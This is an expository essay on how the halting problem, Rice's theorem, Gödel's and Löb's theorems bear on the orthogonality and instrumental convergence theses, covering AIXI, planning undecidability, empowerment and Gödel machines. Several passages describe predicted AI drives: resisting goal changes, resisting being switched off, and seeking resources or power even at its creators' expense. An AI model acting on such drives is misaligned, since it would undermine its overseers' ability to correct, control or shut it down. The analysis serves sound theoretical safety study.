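# Whether Limits of Computability and Provability Constrain Goal-Directed AI

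## What the theorems say, and the two theses about AI goals

Theorems in computability theory and mathematical logic, the earliest from the 1930s, set limits on what algorithms can compute and what formal systems of mathematics can prove. A goal-directed AI is a program that chooses its actions by how far it expects them to serve some goal, so the theorems apply to it if it meets their conditions. Their consequences for its behaviour are less clear. Two theses about advanced AI are at issue. The orthogonality thesis is that more or less any level of intelligence can go with more or less any goal. The instrumental convergence thesis is that agents with widely different goals will pursue many of the same intermediate ends, such as resources and their own survival. Arguments for both are usually about an agent that can work out what serves its goal. If some of this is impossible to work out,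 one or both theses might need changing.

### Programs that no program can judge

A program is a finite text in some fixed programming language. A computer follows the text step by step on a given input, and the run either stops, perhaps with an answer, or goes on forever. A problem is computable if some program always stops with the right answer. The halting problem is to find a single program that takes any program, always stops, and correctly reports whether the program it was given would stop. Alan Turing showed in 1936 that no such program exists. A class of yes-or-no questions is undecidable if no single program answers every question in it correctly, so the halting problem is undecidable.

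Strachey (1965) published the proof in a short letter, after Turing had explained it to him in 1953. Suppose a tester T can correctly determine, for every program, whether it stops. We can then write a program P that begins by applying T to P itself. P loops forever if T's output is "stops", and stops at once if the output is "never stops". Either way T is wrong about P, so no tester is right about every program.

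This argument applies however fast or intelligent T is. But it depends on T having to answer for every program, and on the programs having unlimited time and memory.

We can confirm that a program stops by running it and waiting, but there is no general rule for when to give up. A second program could run the first, print "runs forever" at the start, and change its answer to "stops" if the first program ends. Its last answer is always right, but while the answer is "runs forever", there is no general way to know whether it will change. A question is limit computable if a program can answer it in this way, eventually settling on the right answer. The standard example is whether a program halts.

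Nearly every question about a program's behaviour is undecidable, not only whether it halts. Rice (1953), in *Classes of Recursively Enumerable Sets and Their Decision Problems*, stated the result as "no nontrivial class is completely recursive". In current terms, the result covers any property that depends only on what a program computes, not on how it is written. If some programs have the property and others lack it, no program can decide, for arbitrary programs, which have it.

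The proof turns a detector for the property into a solution of the halting problem. Take the property of doubling one's input, and suppose a detector D could recognise every doubling program from its text. To find out whether some program *a* stops on an input *i*, write a new program *t* but do not run it. On receiving a number *n*, *t* first runs *a* on *i*, throws the result away, and then returns 2*n*. If *a* stops on *i*, then *t* doubles every number. If *a* does not stop, *t* never returns anything, so it is not a doubling program. D's verdict on the text of *t* would therefore settle whether *a* stops, for any *a* and *i* whatever, and nothing can do that. Doubling plays no special part here. For another property, replace the last step of *t* with some program that has it. (This assumes that a program which never answers lacks the property. If it has the property, run the same argument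 on the opposite one.)

Rice's theorem applies to questions about a program's behaviour, and only when the checker must handle every possible program. Questions about the program's text, such as how long it is or whether it contains a certain instruction, are decidable. Programmers can also choose to write only programs whose behaviour is easy to check.

### What a formal system cannot prove

A formal system consists of a precise language, a set of axioms, and rules for deriving further statements from them. The axioms and rules must be mechanical enough for a program to check any proposed proof. Fenner (2007), in *Gödel’s Incompleteness Theorem for Computer Users*, estimates that a good student could write such a program in a few weeks. The usual example of a formal system is Peano arithmetic. It has a handful of axioms about zero, the next number, addition and multiplication, plus the principle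 of induction: if zero has a property, and the number after any number with that property also has it, then every natural number has it. A system is consistent if it never proves both a statement and its negation.

Gödel's first incompleteness theorem follows from the halting problem. Let F be a formal system that can describe programs and that proves only true statements about whether they stop. If F could settle whether each program stops, a halting tester would exist. Given a program *p*, the tester would check all possible texts in order of length until it found a proof in F of "*p* stops" or of "*p* never stops". Since no halting tester exists, F must prove neither statement for some *p*. This *p* runs forever, because if it stopped, a record of its steps would amount to a proof in F that it stops. So "*p* never stops" is true, and F cannot prove it.

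Fenner also gives a specific example, a program that searches through all proofs in F for a proof that the program itself never stops, and stops if it finds one. If it found one, F would prove both that the program never stops and, from the record of the run, that it stops. A consistent F cannot prove both, so the program never stops, and F has no proof that it never stops. G is the statement that this program never stops.

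The derivation from halting assumed that F is right about which programs stop. J. Barkley Rosser showed in 1936 that it is enough to assume F is consistent. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Gödel’s Incompleteness Theorems* states that any consistent formal system capable of a certain amount of elementary arithmetic leaves some statement of its own language neither provable nor refutable. The arithmetic has to include both addition and multiplication. The theorem does not apply to Presburger arithmetic, which has only addition. That system proves or refutes every statement in its language, and a program can determine which. The theorem also does not apply to Euclidean geometry in a suitable formulation.

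A statement that F can neither prove nor refute is independent of F, and the last two words matter. Anyone may add the statement to F as a new axiom, and then the enlarged system proves it trivially, though the enlarged system will have independent statements of its own. Nor does independence from one system put a truth beyond human reach. In 1944 Reuben Goodstein proved that certain sequences of whole numbers, which typically begin by growing enormously, always come down to zero in the end. Laurie Kirby and Jeff Paris showed in 1982 that Peano arithmetic cannot prove this. Goodstein's proof stands. It simply uses more than Peano arithmetic. (Logicians often call an independent statement "undecidable" as well, which invites confusion with the undecidability of a class of questions. Here "independent" is for single statements and "undecidable" for classes.)

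The second incompleteness theorem concerns one independent statement in particular. Picture a program that searches through all proofs in F and stops if it meets a contradiction. That F is consistent is just the claim that this program never stops, so F can express its own consistency. Write Con(F) for that statement. The argument above, that if F is consistent then G is true, is simple enough for F to carry out itself, so F proves "if Con(F), then G". If F also proved Con(F), it would prove G, and a consistent F cannot. Hence:

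If F is consistent, then F ⊬ Con(F).

The sign ⊢ means "proves", and ⊬ means "does not prove". This theorem requires F to contain slightly more arithmetic than the first theorem does, but Peano arithmetic contains more than enough.

Löb's theorem, published in 1955, extends this from consistency to trustworthiness in general. Write Prov(A) for the statement, expressed within F, that A has a proof in F. One would like F to vouch for itself by proving, for each statement A, "if A has a proof in F, then A is true". The set of all these assertions is the soundness schema. They look like the most harmless things a system could assert about itself. Yet:

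F ⊢ Prov(A) → A if and only if F ⊢ A.

F can prove that "if F proves A, then A is true" only when it can already prove A. It therefore cannot prove this for any statement it is unable to prove, which includes every false statement if F proves nothing false.

This follows from the second incompleteness theorem. Suppose F proves Prov(A) → A but does not prove A. Then adding "not A" to F as an axiom produces no contradiction. Call the enlarged system F′. Since F′ has both "not A" and Prov(A) → A, it proves that A has no proof in F. This also proves that F′ is consistent, because any contradiction derived from "not A" would give a proof of A in F. So F′ would be a consistent system that proves its own consistency, which the theorem rules out. F must therefore prove A. The result is a problem for an agent that wants a proof that its successor's proofs are reliable, when both use the same system.

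### Impossible, expensive and merely unproved

People who apply these theorems to AI often draw too much from them, and the slips are of three kinds.

One mistake is to treat an undecidable class as if it contained questions without answers. A program that only prints the digit 1 stops, even though the halting problem is undecidable. No single yes-or-no question can be undecidable. For example, Goldbach's conjecture, that every even number above 2 is the sum of two primes, is equivalent to the claim that a short program searching for a counterexample never stops. If one program prints "yes" and another prints "no", one of them gives the correct answer about the conjecture, whether or not anybody can tell which. Undecidability rules out a single method that answers every question in the class. *The Unverifiability of Artificial General Intelligence (AGI) Alignment, Static and Dynamic* (Gumbau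 Mezquita, 2026) uses Rice's theorem to argue that no algorithm can certify safe behaviour for AI systems in general, but allows that one fixed, finite system may be open to verification at one moment. This is a large concession, because Rice's theorem does not rule out verifying a single system that its developer built to be checked.

An undecidable problem is also different from an intractable one, which is computable in principle but would take more time or memory than anyone has. Take a machine with 1,000 bits of memory and no input from outside. It has 2^1000 possible states, so if it runs for more steps than that, it must have repeated a state and will loop forever. Whether it stops is therefore computable by running it and counting the steps. But 2^1000 is about 10^301, and no real machine will ever count that far, so the question is intractable. Since every physical computer has finite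 memory, the obstacle to predicting one is, strictly, the time and memory required. Gumbau Mezquita makes the same distinction, holding that the safety of one fixed finite system is decidable but in the worst case intractable, and that undecidability returns when a verifier has to handle finite systems of every size. The difference matters in practice to a builder of agents. Both kinds of problem may have easy instances and good approximations, but an intractable problem may also have a faster complete method that nobody has found yet, while an undecidable one has no complete method at all.

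Finally, an agent can believe a statement, and act sensibly on it, without being able to prove it. Peano arithmetic cannot prove its own consistency, and neither can Zermelo-Fraenkel set theory (ZFC), the much stronger system in which mathematicians can derive practically all ordinary mathematics. Almost everyone in the field believes both are consistent, as Fenner remarks, and continues to use them. Gerhard Gentzen proved the consistency of Peano arithmetic in 1936, using a principle from outside the system. An agent offered a bet that set theory will yield no contradiction this year can decide without a proof by estimating the probability of a contradiction, which it could reasonably put very low. Uncertainty about a statement whose truth already follows from what one knows, but which one has not worked out, is called logical uncertainty. Gödel's theorems allow an agent to be 99% sure of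 a statement it cannot prove, but they are much more restrictive for an agent whose designers have forbidden it to act without a proof.

### Omohundro's drives and Bostrom's two theses

The predictions about AI goals began with the computer scientist Steve Omohundro, who argued in *The Basic AI Drives* (2007) that sufficiently advanced AI systems of any design would show certain "drives", by which he meant tendencies "present unless explicitly counteracted". The four that matter most here are self-improvement, goal preservation, self-protection and resource acquisition.

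Omohundro's *AGI-08 Talk* (2009), the transcript of a conference talk on the paper, derives all four drives from a robot whose only purpose is to play chess. A better algorithm would improve every future game, so the robot has reason to improve itself. If its goal changed, all its later actions would serve some other end, so it has reason to protect the goal. It can't play chess if someone switches it off, so it has reason to prevent that. More space, time, energy and matter would let it play more or better chess, so it has reason to acquire them. Omohundro later reduced each drive to a single conditional in *The Basic AI Drives in One Sentence* (2016). For example, if your goal is good chess, and changing the goal would mean less chess, then you should resist the change.

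The list rests on an argument from economics. An agent that prefers Memphis to New York, New York to Chicago and Chicago to Memphis will use up fuel driving round the three cities and never be better off by its own standards. Omohundro expects a self-improving system to find such faults in itself and remove them, as far as its resources allow, until it behaves as if it were maximising the expected value of a utility function, a numerical score for outcomes. The resource limit matters because removing every inconsistency from its preferences may take a very long computation.

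The philosopher Nick Bostrom stated the idea more carefully in *The Superintelligent Will* (2012). A final goal is one an agent pursues for its own sake, and an instrumental subgoal is one it pursues only because it helps with a final goal. Bostrom's instrumental convergence thesis is that some instrumental values are convergent, meaning that attaining them would make an agent more likely to achieve its goal, whatever that goal is in most cases and in many different circumstances. Many intelligent agents will therefore probably pursue them. He names self-preservation, goal-content integrity (keeping one's final goals as they are), cognitive enhancement, technological perfection and resource acquisition.

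Bostrom avoids the word "drive" because it suggests an inner urge. He observes that people have no drive to file their tax returns, though filing them serves nearly all of their goals. He also qualifies his claims more than Omohundro did. An agent with reliable experts to consult may gain little from becoming more intelligent, and one that arrives after others have claimed all the resources may gain nothing from expanding. But even a modest goal can lead an agent to seek resources. An agent told to make just 32 paperclips might keep acquiring resources to check repeatedly that it had made 32, if it had no better use for its effort.

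In Bostrom's argument, an agent won't pursue something useful unless it recognises that the thing would help. Bostrom says only that this recognition becomes more likely, other things equal, as intelligence rises. The thesis therefore combines a claim about which things are useful with a claim about what agents manage to work out, and limits of computation bear directly on the second claim.

The orthogonality thesis treats intelligence and final goals as separate axes "along which possible agents can freely vary". In Bostrom's wording, "more or less any level of intelligence" could in principle go together with "more or less any final goal". By intelligence he means something like skill at prediction, planning and means-ends reasoning, not wisdom or a sense of what is worth doing, so the thesis can hold even if there are moral truths that a fully rational being would have to obey. "More or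 less" allows for a few exceptions, such as a system too simple to hold a complicated goal. Bostrom adds that the thesis is about what is logically possible and does not imply that it would be easy to give a superintelligent machine a chosen goal.

In *Orthogonality Thesis*, an article in the online reference work Arbital, the AI researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky distinguishes two forms of the thesis, which differ over how much difficulty a goal adds. Suppose aliens offered to pay us a fortune for every paperclip we made. We would have no special trouble thinking about how to make more. We could ask how many paperclips would result from a given policy (a rule that fixes what to do after any history of observations) and search for policies that produced many. The weak form is that, since this problem is tractable, there is a possible agent that makes paperclips for their own sake. The strong form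 is that such an agent need not be twisted, inefficient or blind to anything about itself, and that pursuing a goal adds no difficulty to building an intelligent agent beyond the computational difficulty of the goal.

Strong orthogonality therefore includes a computational condition. One of Yudkowsky's examples is the goal of making a cryptographic hash of the state of the whole universe equal zero as often as possible. Paying us would not help, because we could not begin to work out how to do it. Another is the goal of making the number of apples on a table both even and odd, which is contradictory. Neither example counts against the thesis, because the difficulty lies in the goal itself and would stop a paid human too.

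Yudkowsky limits the condition by counting only the difficulty of finding actions in the outside world as part of the goal. If some goals were especially hard for an agent to keep or to pass on to a successor, that would be evidence against strong orthogonality. Löb's theorem does not provide such evidence, because it is not about goals, and an agent that wanted human happiness would face the same difficulty as one that wanted paperclips.

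The two theses would have to be refuted in different ways. Weak orthogonality is the claim that certain agents can exist, so an opponent has to show that no design could combine a given goal with high intelligence, not just that one design cannot hold the goal. Instrumental convergence is a claim about a tendency across many goals and situations, so rare exceptions do not refute it. A diagonal argument like Turing's is therefore poorly suited to refuting either thesis, because it works by constructing one program that a given method gets wrong. To threaten convergence, a theorem would have to show that cases where an agent cannot work out what would help it are common among the goals and environments that matter, and no theorem stated so far shows this.

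So we can ask three questions about any particular agent. What can it compute or prove, given the conditions it actually meets? Do the limits weaken or strengthen its tendency to seek resources, survival and self-improvement? And can its intelligence and final goals still vary independently?

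## AIXI, an ideal agent that no computer can run

In 2000 the computer scientist Marcus Hutter proposed AIXI, a mathematically defined agent meant to be the best possible at pursuing goals in a world it knows nothing about in advance. AIXI would have to weigh every computable hypothesis about its surroundings, which no program can do. But its definition is exact, so we can say which parts of ideal behaviour no computer can carry out, and then ask whether the tendencies that Omohundro and Bostrom predict depend on those parts.

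### How AIXI chooses an action

At each step t, AIXI takes an action aₜ, and its environment returns a percept eₜ, which consists of an observation and a reward rₜ between 0 and 1. AIXI's final goal is to collect as much reward as it can over time. A discount function gives the reward at each step a weight γₜ, usually smaller for later steps, and the weights must add up to a finite total.

AIXI does not know which environment it is in, so it considers every environment that a program could produce. An environment ν is a program that takes in actions and returns percepts, possibly with some randomness. Write ν(e₁…eₘ ‖ a₁…aₘ) for the probability that ν returns the percepts e₁ to eₘ if the agent takes the actions a₁ to aₘ. Each environment starts with a weight w(ν), conventionally 2^−K(ν), where K(ν) is the length in bits of the shortest program for ν. An environment that needs 10 more bits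 than another therefore starts with 1/1024 of its weight. The weighted sum of all the environments is the mixture ξ:

ξ(e₁…eₘ ‖ a₁…aₘ) = Σ w(ν) · ν(e₁…eₘ ‖ a₁…aₘ), summed over all ν.

The mixture learns from experience without any further rule. Suppose the longer program predicted ten percepts with certainty, while the shorter one gave each a probability of 1/2. The shorter program's term has then shrunk by a factor of 2^10 = 1024, and the two hypotheses have equal weight.

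AIXI plans with this mixture. If its life ends at step m, its choice at step t is

aₜ = arg max(aₜ) Σ(eₜ) max(aₜ₊₁) Σ(eₜ₊₁) … max(aₘ) Σ(eₘ) [γₜrₜ + … + γₘrₘ] · ξ(e₁…eₘ ‖ a₁…aₘ).

This formula is easiest to read from right to left. For each complete history up to step m, it adds up the discounted rewards from step t onward and multiplies the total by the probability the mixture gives that history. Each Σ adds over the percepts the agent might receive, which it does not control. Each max takes the value of the best action the agent could choose. The "arg max" at the front returns the best next action itself rather than its value. Everything before step t has already happened, so it stays fixed. For an agent with an endless future, m grows without limit.

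AIXI explores when an action is likely to reveal something that will bring more reward later, even though its formula contains no explicit instruction to explore. According to *From AGI to ASI*, a Google DeepMind report by Genewein, Franklin and colleagues (2026), AIXI is optimal in the sense that no agent has a higher expected reward averaged over all computable environments with these weights. Other agents may still beat it in a particular environment.

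### How far AIXI is from computable

*On the Computability of AIXI* (Leike and Hutter, 2015) gives a short proof, similar to Turing's, that no program computes AIXI. If some program did, we could write an environment μ that runs this program alongside the agent. The environment gives a reward of 0 as long as the agent acts as the program would, and a reward of 1 at every step after the agent first deviates. Since μ is computable, it has some positive weight w(μ).

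In μ, AIXI always acts as its own program would, so it earns nothing, and its expected reward, as a fraction of the maximum, eventually falls below w(μ). But μ has predicted every percept with certainty, so AIXI's confidence in μ is still at least w(μ). Since any deviation in μ earns the maximum reward from then on, deviating is worth at least w(μ), which is more than AIXI expects from carrying on. AIXI should therefore deviate, which contradicts the assumption that it always acts as its program would.

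The proof works for any programming language used to measure program length. It doesn't show that computable agents must do badly in the actual world. Every computable agent fails in this way in some environment, but this is a contradiction only for an agent that is supposed to be optimal over all computable environments.

Logicians rank uncomputable problems in the arithmetical hierarchy. Computable problems are at the bottom, and limit computable problems come next. These are exactly the problems a program could solve with a halting oracle, an imaginary device that always reports correctly whether a program stops. One level higher are the problems on which a program with a halting oracle could make guesses that eventually settle on the right answer, and further levels need stronger oracles. Deciding whether a program stops on every possible input is beyond the limit computable level. The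 answer is yes only if the program stops at some step for each of infinitely many inputs, and no program can make guesses that eventually settle on the right answer in every case.

Leike and Hutter argue that a useful ideal should at least be limit computable, because ordinary programs cannot approach one that is not. Two obstacles keep AIXI, as Hutter first defined it, from being limit computable.

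One problem is ties between actions. Suppose a program can only estimate the values of two actions, with estimates that improve forever. If the values differ, the estimates will eventually separate. If the values are equal, the estimates will keep getting closer, and the program can never tell whether the values are equal or differ by an amount too small to detect yet. Determining that two actions are equally good can move the agent's task up a whole level of the hierarchy, even though it doesn't matter which one the agent takes. An agent avoids the problem if it accepts any action within some small margin ε of the best, since it can stop refining its estimates once they are accurate enough.

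The other obstacle is that an environment may end, meaning that its program falls into an endless loop and never returns another percept. Wyeth and Hutter (2025) point out in *Value Under Ignorance in Universal Artificial Intelligence* that no algorithm can filter such programs out of the mixture. In the formula above, a history that ends before step m adds nothing to the sum, so as m grows without limit, only rewards in histories that last forever count.

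Leike and Hutter illustrate the consequence with a choice between two actions. One gives a reward of 1, and then the environment ends. The other gives a small reward, such as 0.01, and the environment continues forever with no further reward. The original AIXI chooses the second action and loses 99% of the reward it could have had. A flaw in AIXI's definition causes this apparent survival instinct. It is not an instrumental subgoal in Bostrom's sense, because surviving brings the agent no further reward.

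The flaw also makes AIXI harder to compute, because the agent has to judge whether an environment goes on forever. Leike and Hutter fix this by counting each reward when it arrives, whatever happens afterwards. Because rewards are never negative, looking further ahead can only add to the total, so a program can approach the total from below. With this definition, some policy within ε of optimal is limit computable, for any ε above zero and any programming language. ε can also shrink towards zero over time.

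| Agent with an endless, discounted future | Exactly optimal | Within ε of optimal |
|---|---|---|
| Knows its environment, which is computable and never ends | Limit computable | Computable |
| AIXI, original definition of value | At most two levels above limit computable | At most one level above limit computable |
| AIXI, revised definition of value | At most one level above limit computable | Limit computable |

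The table gives upper bounds. The proofs that the original AIXI is not limit computable, exactly or within ε, use specially constructed programming languages. For the revised AIXI, Leike and Hutter prove that the exact version is not computable, but they do not rule out that it is limit computable.

Acting near-optimally can also require solving the halting problem. In one of their constructions, the agent sees a signal that stands for some program and then chooses between two actions. The first gives a reward of 1/2 forever. The second gives a reward of 1 forever if the program halts, and otherwise the environment ends. If the programming language gives this environment enough initial weight, every policy within 1/9 of optimal has to take the second action exactly when the program halts, and so would solve the halting problem.

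Limit computability is also a weak guarantee for an agent, because the agent may have to act before the program has settled on a good action.

### Planning in a known environment

Much of this difficulty disappears if the agent already knows its environment. Suppose the environment is computable and never ends, and each reward counts 0.99 times as much as the one before it. With rewards of at most 1, the total is at most 1 + 0.99 + 0.99² + … = 100. The rewards after the first n steps add at most 100 × 0.99^n to this total, which falls below 0.01 when n reaches 917. The agent can therefore compute a near-optimal policy by planning perfectly for 917 steps and ignoring the rest, which loses less than 0.01 out of a possible 100.

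The obvious method is to examine every possible history. Two actions and two observations give four combinations per step, so 917 steps give 4^917 histories, or about 10^552. If we accept an error of 1% of the maximum total, 459 steps are enough, but that still leaves about 10^276 histories. The problem is therefore computable, but this method is intractable.

A faster method may exist for a particular environment. Suppose the environment has only two states and the agent can observe which one it is in. The agent can then work backwards from step 917, recording the best action for each state at each step. That takes eight multiplications per step (two states, two actions and two possible next states), or 7,336 in total. We therefore can't infer how much computation the best method needs from the 4^917 figure, which applies to only one method.

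Planning becomes harder when an agent's observations do not reveal the state of the environment. The standard model of this situation is a partially observable Markov decision process, or POMDP, which has a finite number of states and known probabilities for how each action moves the environment between them. The agent sees only an observation that several states may share. According to earlier results that Leike and Hutter cite, planning takes a reasonable amount of time if the agent can see the state. If it can't, and the number of steps is finite, planning is still computable, but nobody knows a fast general method for it.

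With an unlimited number of steps, the problem can become undecidable. Madani, Hanks and Condon (1999), in *On the Undecidability of Probabilistic Planning*, prove that no algorithm can correctly decide, for every POMDP and every threshold, whether some policy has an expected value above the threshold. Their proof uses a machine that reads symbols and changes state at random, with probabilities that depend on the symbol. It was already known to be undecidable whether some string of symbols makes such a machine accept with a probability above a given threshold. If we treat the symbols as actions, this becomes a planning problem for an agent that can see nothing.

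The result also holds with discounting, even though the 917 steps above are enough to approximate the best possible value. A good enough approximation can show that a best value of 50.2 exceeds a threshold of 50, but if the best value is exactly 50, no approximation can rule out that it is slightly higher. So with discounting, the undecidability comes entirely from cases where the best value equals the threshold, and an agent that doesn't care about tiny differences can ignore those cases.

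Even approximation is undecidable when an agent does not discount future rewards, because it cannot treat the distant future as negligible. The 1999 abstract extends the undecidability to approximation in general terms, but *On the undecidability of probabilistic planning and related stochastic optimization problems* (Madani, Hanks and Condon, 2003) limits this to undiscounted goals. Whether the theorem is a practical obstacle thus depends on how the agent weighs future rewards against present ones, and on whether it must handle every POMDP or only the one it is in.

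### What survives approximation

Several researchers have tried to bring AIXI closer to something a computer could run. Hutter's version, AIXItl, considers only programs up to length l that take at most time t per step. Each program must come with a proof that it never overestimates its expected reward, and AIXItl follows the program with the highest estimate. AIXItl is computable, but the work at each step grows in proportion to 2^l, so it is impractical to run even with a length limit of only 1,000 bits. Provability also limits AIXItl, because it never chooses a good program if the formal system cannot prove that the program's estimates are not too high. Wyeth and Hutter note that whether AIXItl converges to AIXI depends on the strength of its proof system.

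Joel Veness and colleagues built a practical approximation of AIXI in 2011. They replaced the mixture over all programs with a much smaller family of models, and they replaced the exhaustive search with random sampling. Their agent learned simple games, including a version of Pac-Man in which it could see only part of the maze.

Self-AIXI, which Elliot Catt and colleagues introduced in 2023, avoids AIXI's exhaustive search by predicting its own future behaviour from its past actions. It then chooses the action with the highest expected reward, assuming it will go on to behave as predicted. Under suitable assumptions, its performance converges to AIXI's. Although Self-AIXI is simpler, no computer can run it because it still uses a mixture over all computable environments.

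Suppose that control of some resource is so useful that every policy without it loses at least 5% of the maximum reward. A policy within 1% of optimal must then acquire the resource, because going without it would lose more than the permitted 1%. So the difference between exact AIXI and a near-optimal version matters for instrumental convergence only when a subgoal adds little to the reward. This argument does not cover agents that are far from optimal because they lack time or memory, which may include every real agent.

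It also doesn't show that an optimal agent will find resources useful, since that depends on the agent's beliefs. In *Nonparametric General Reinforcement Learning*, Leike (2016) constructs starting weights that make AIXI follow almost any chosen policy, as long as the policy keeps earning some reward. The weights favour environments in which any departure from the policy leads to zero reward forever, so AIXI never departs from it and never learns whether this is true. For example, it can get stuck with a policy that predicts only a third of the bits in a sequence correctly, when random guessing would get half. An AIXI with such weights could ignore every opportunity to gain resources and still be optimal under those weights.

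Hayashi and Takahashi (2025), in *Universal AI maximizes Variational Empowerment*, argue for a much stronger tendency to seek power. Empowerment measures how much an agent's choice of actions determines what happens next, and is high when the agent can bring about many distinguishable futures. They claim that Self-AIXI seeks high empowerment for its own sake, as well as for the reward it might bring. If so, keeping options open would be part of the agent's objective and would not depend on the agent recognising that options are useful.

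Their argument starts from a term in the objective that measures the mismatch between the agent's predictions of its own actions and the optimal policy. They show that a standard approximation of empowerment equals the statistical dependence between actions and futures, minus this mismatch. The mismatch goes to zero as the agent learns, so they conclude that the agent maximises empowerment.

I don't think this conclusion follows.

 

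Reducing the mismatch to zero makes the approximation accurate but does not increase the quantity being approximated. Imagine one room with a single button that gives a reward of 1 per step, and another with ten levers that each give 0.9 and do different things. The optimal policy is to stay with the button. As Self-AIXI learns this policy, the mismatch vanishes, and the agent ends up in the room with fewer options. Hayashi and Takahashi also added the mismatch term themselves, and setting its weight to zero gives back the original Self-AIXI. They acknowledge in their appendix that the term can drop out when the optimal policy involves no randomness, and AIXI always has an optimal policy without randomness.

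The ordinary instrumental argument remains, and it doesn't depend on an extra drive. Wyeth and Hutter remark that AIXI would arguably seek power even at its creators' expense, whatever rewards they gave it, because power helps it get more reward. Alexander Turner and colleagues have proved related theorems for simpler environments.

### Goals other than reward

AIXI as Hutter defined it can pursue only reward. Wyeth and Hutter replace the sum of rewards with a utility function that scores whole histories, and leave the mixture over environments unchanged. They prove that an optimal policy exists whenever the utility function is continuous, meaning that a long enough initial part of a history determines its utility to any desired precision. Stuart Armstrong has used AIXI to defend the orthogonality thesis, and the generalised version suits that purpose better because its goal can vary.

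Some goals fail the condition. Suppose an agent may press a button once, and pressing it at step t is worth 1 − 1/t. Pressing it one step later is always worth more, but never pressing it is worth nothing, so no policy is optimal. This is a very mild exception to orthogonality, because an agent that presses the button at step 1,000 gets 0.999, and more intelligence could add no more than 0.001.

Changing the goal doesn't necessarily make the agent harder to compute either. If a program can approach the utility of every history from below, and the utility function is continuous and never negative, then a program can also approach the best achievable expected utility from below. Wyeth and Hutter prove this for a version of expected utility that uses the worst case for any history the environment leaves unfinished. A goal with an uncomputable utility function may be harder to pursue, but under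 strong orthogonality, that difficulty is already part of the goal.

Whether the agent protects itself depends heavily on the treatment of unfinished histories. In an example from Wyeth and Hutter, one action always pays 1 safely. Each time the agent takes the other action, it has a 1/2 chance of receiving 2 and a 1/2 chance of ending the environment. Successive rewards are weighted 1/2, 1/4, 1/8 and so on. If an ending means death and no further reward, always playing safe is worth 1 and always taking the risk is worth 2/3, so the agent plays safe.

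But an ending might only mean that the hypothesis has stopped making predictions. The agent could then assume the worst reward possible in this environment, which is 1 per step. Under that assumption the risky policy is worth 4/3, and the agent takes the risk, even though the environment and the rewards are unchanged. Negative rewards can make the agent prefer ending to survival. Wyeth and Hutter cite work by Jarryd Martin, Tom Everitt and Hutter on the suicidal behaviour of agents whose rewards are all negative, for whom an ending worth zero is an improvement. Self-preservation therefore depends on what the agent expects to lose by ending, as the instrumental argument would predict.

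### The top of the scale

Genewein and colleagues treat AIXI as the upper end of a continuous scale of intelligence, the Legg-Hutter score. This score measures an agent's average performance over all computable tasks, with more weight on simpler tasks. AIXI has the highest possible score by definition. Real systems can approach it, and some known algorithms are guaranteed to improve as they get more computing power. The brute-force versions are of little practical use because they need very rapidly growing computing power for steady gains.

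On this view, uncomputability puts the top of the scale out of reach but does not determine where progress below it must stop. Genewein and colleagues list Gödel's theorems and the halting problem among the limits on any superintelligence, but add that we can rarely infer from such limits whether a particular ability is possible. A weakness of the scale is that it ranks agents only relative to the programming language chosen to set the weights. Leike shows that the score depends heavily on this choice, so changing the language can make a poor agent look nearly ideal.

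AIXI also differs from any real agent in that it is not part of the world it models. It is uncomputable but considers only computable environments, so none of its hypotheses describes a world that contains a machine running AIXI. Although it can learn to avoid actions that lead to zero reward, it cannot represent the fact that a particular computer is producing its choices and that someone might unplug it. Omohundro's chess robot has to understand this about itself before it has a reason to resist being unplugged.

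*Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* (Meulemans, Nasser and colleagues, 2025) extends the theory to agents that are part of the world they predict. Each of the agent's hypotheses describes a whole universe that includes the agent, so it predicts its own actions along with its percepts. To avoid a contradiction like Turing's, the paper uses a reflective oracle, an imaginary device that answers questions about programs that may themselves consult it. The oracle can answer at random in borderline cases that would otherwise lead to a contradiction. Such an oracle is not computable, although Leike describes one that is limit computable.

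The standard theory does not include self-improvement, because AIXI's choices are already optimal by its own criterion and its program is not part of any world it considers. An agent that can rewrite itself needs a description of its own program and a way to judge whether a proposed replacement would be better.

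## A self-improving agent that acts only on proof

Omohundro and Bostrom both expect an advanced agent to improve itself while keeping its goal. These tendencies can conflict, because a rewrite that makes the agent more capable might also change what it pursues. The most cautious agent would accept a rewrite only after proving that it serves the current goal. Gödel's and Löb's theorems limit what such an agent can prove about its own proofs.

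### The Gödel machine

The computer scientist Jürgen Schmidhuber described such an agent in *Gödel Machines* (2003). Its initial program has two parts. One part deals with the outside world by some ordinary method, which need not be very good. The other part searches for proofs, using axioms that describe the hardware, the program's initial code, the designers' assumptions about the environment, and a utility function u, such as the expected total reward over the rest of the machine's life. The utility function also takes account of computation time, including the time spent searching for proofs.

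The searcher looks for a replacement program together with a proof of what Schmidhuber calls the target theorem. In simplified notation, this is

u(switch at time t₁) > u(do not switch at time t₁).

The time t₁ is slightly in the future because the machine needs a moment to check the proof and make the switch. Once it has a proof, it runs the replacement program, which may rewrite any of the software, including the proof searcher. The searcher can extend a proof only by adding an axiom, applying a rule of inference or recording an observation of the machine's own state, so a proof cannot contain an invalid step.

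This design preserves the machine's goal. Both sides of the inequality use the current utility function u, so the machine will adopt a different one only if it can prove that switching scores higher under u. Omohundro's chess robot protects its goal for the same reason.

By Schmidhuber's Global Optimality Theorem, the machine will not settle for a small improvement today if that would make it miss a much better one next week. If the machine does not switch, its present program continues to search and may find the better rewrite later, so the right-hand side of the target theorem already includes the value of waiting. A proof of the target theorem therefore shows that switching now is better than waiting for any alternative the search might produce.

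Schmidhuber assumes only that the axioms are consistent, which is too weak because consistent axioms can be false. For example, if Peano arithmetic is consistent, it remains consistent when we add the false axiom "Peano arithmetic is inconsistent." The guarantee needs the machine's theorems about u to be true, which depends on whether its axioms describe the hardware and the environment correctly. *Self-Reference in Large Language Models* (2026) extends the optimality theorem to a scheme for self-improving language models by adding a fixed set of axioms and a fixed utility function. The guarantee still covers only changes with a certified proof, so it doesn't apply to a model that adopts whatever changes seem to work.

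The proof search is also very slow. The searcher tries programs that write proofs, and gives each program w a share of the running time equal to an initial probability P(w). If w needs f steps to produce a proof, the search takes at most a small multiple of f/P(w) steps. Suppose w consists of 100 instructions, each chosen from two possibilities. Then 1/P(w) is 2^100, about 10^30. Schmidhuber calls the search optimal because this factor doesn't grow with the difficulty of the problem. The machine may later rewrite the searcher to reduce the factor, but it must first find a proof that the rewrite is worthwhile.

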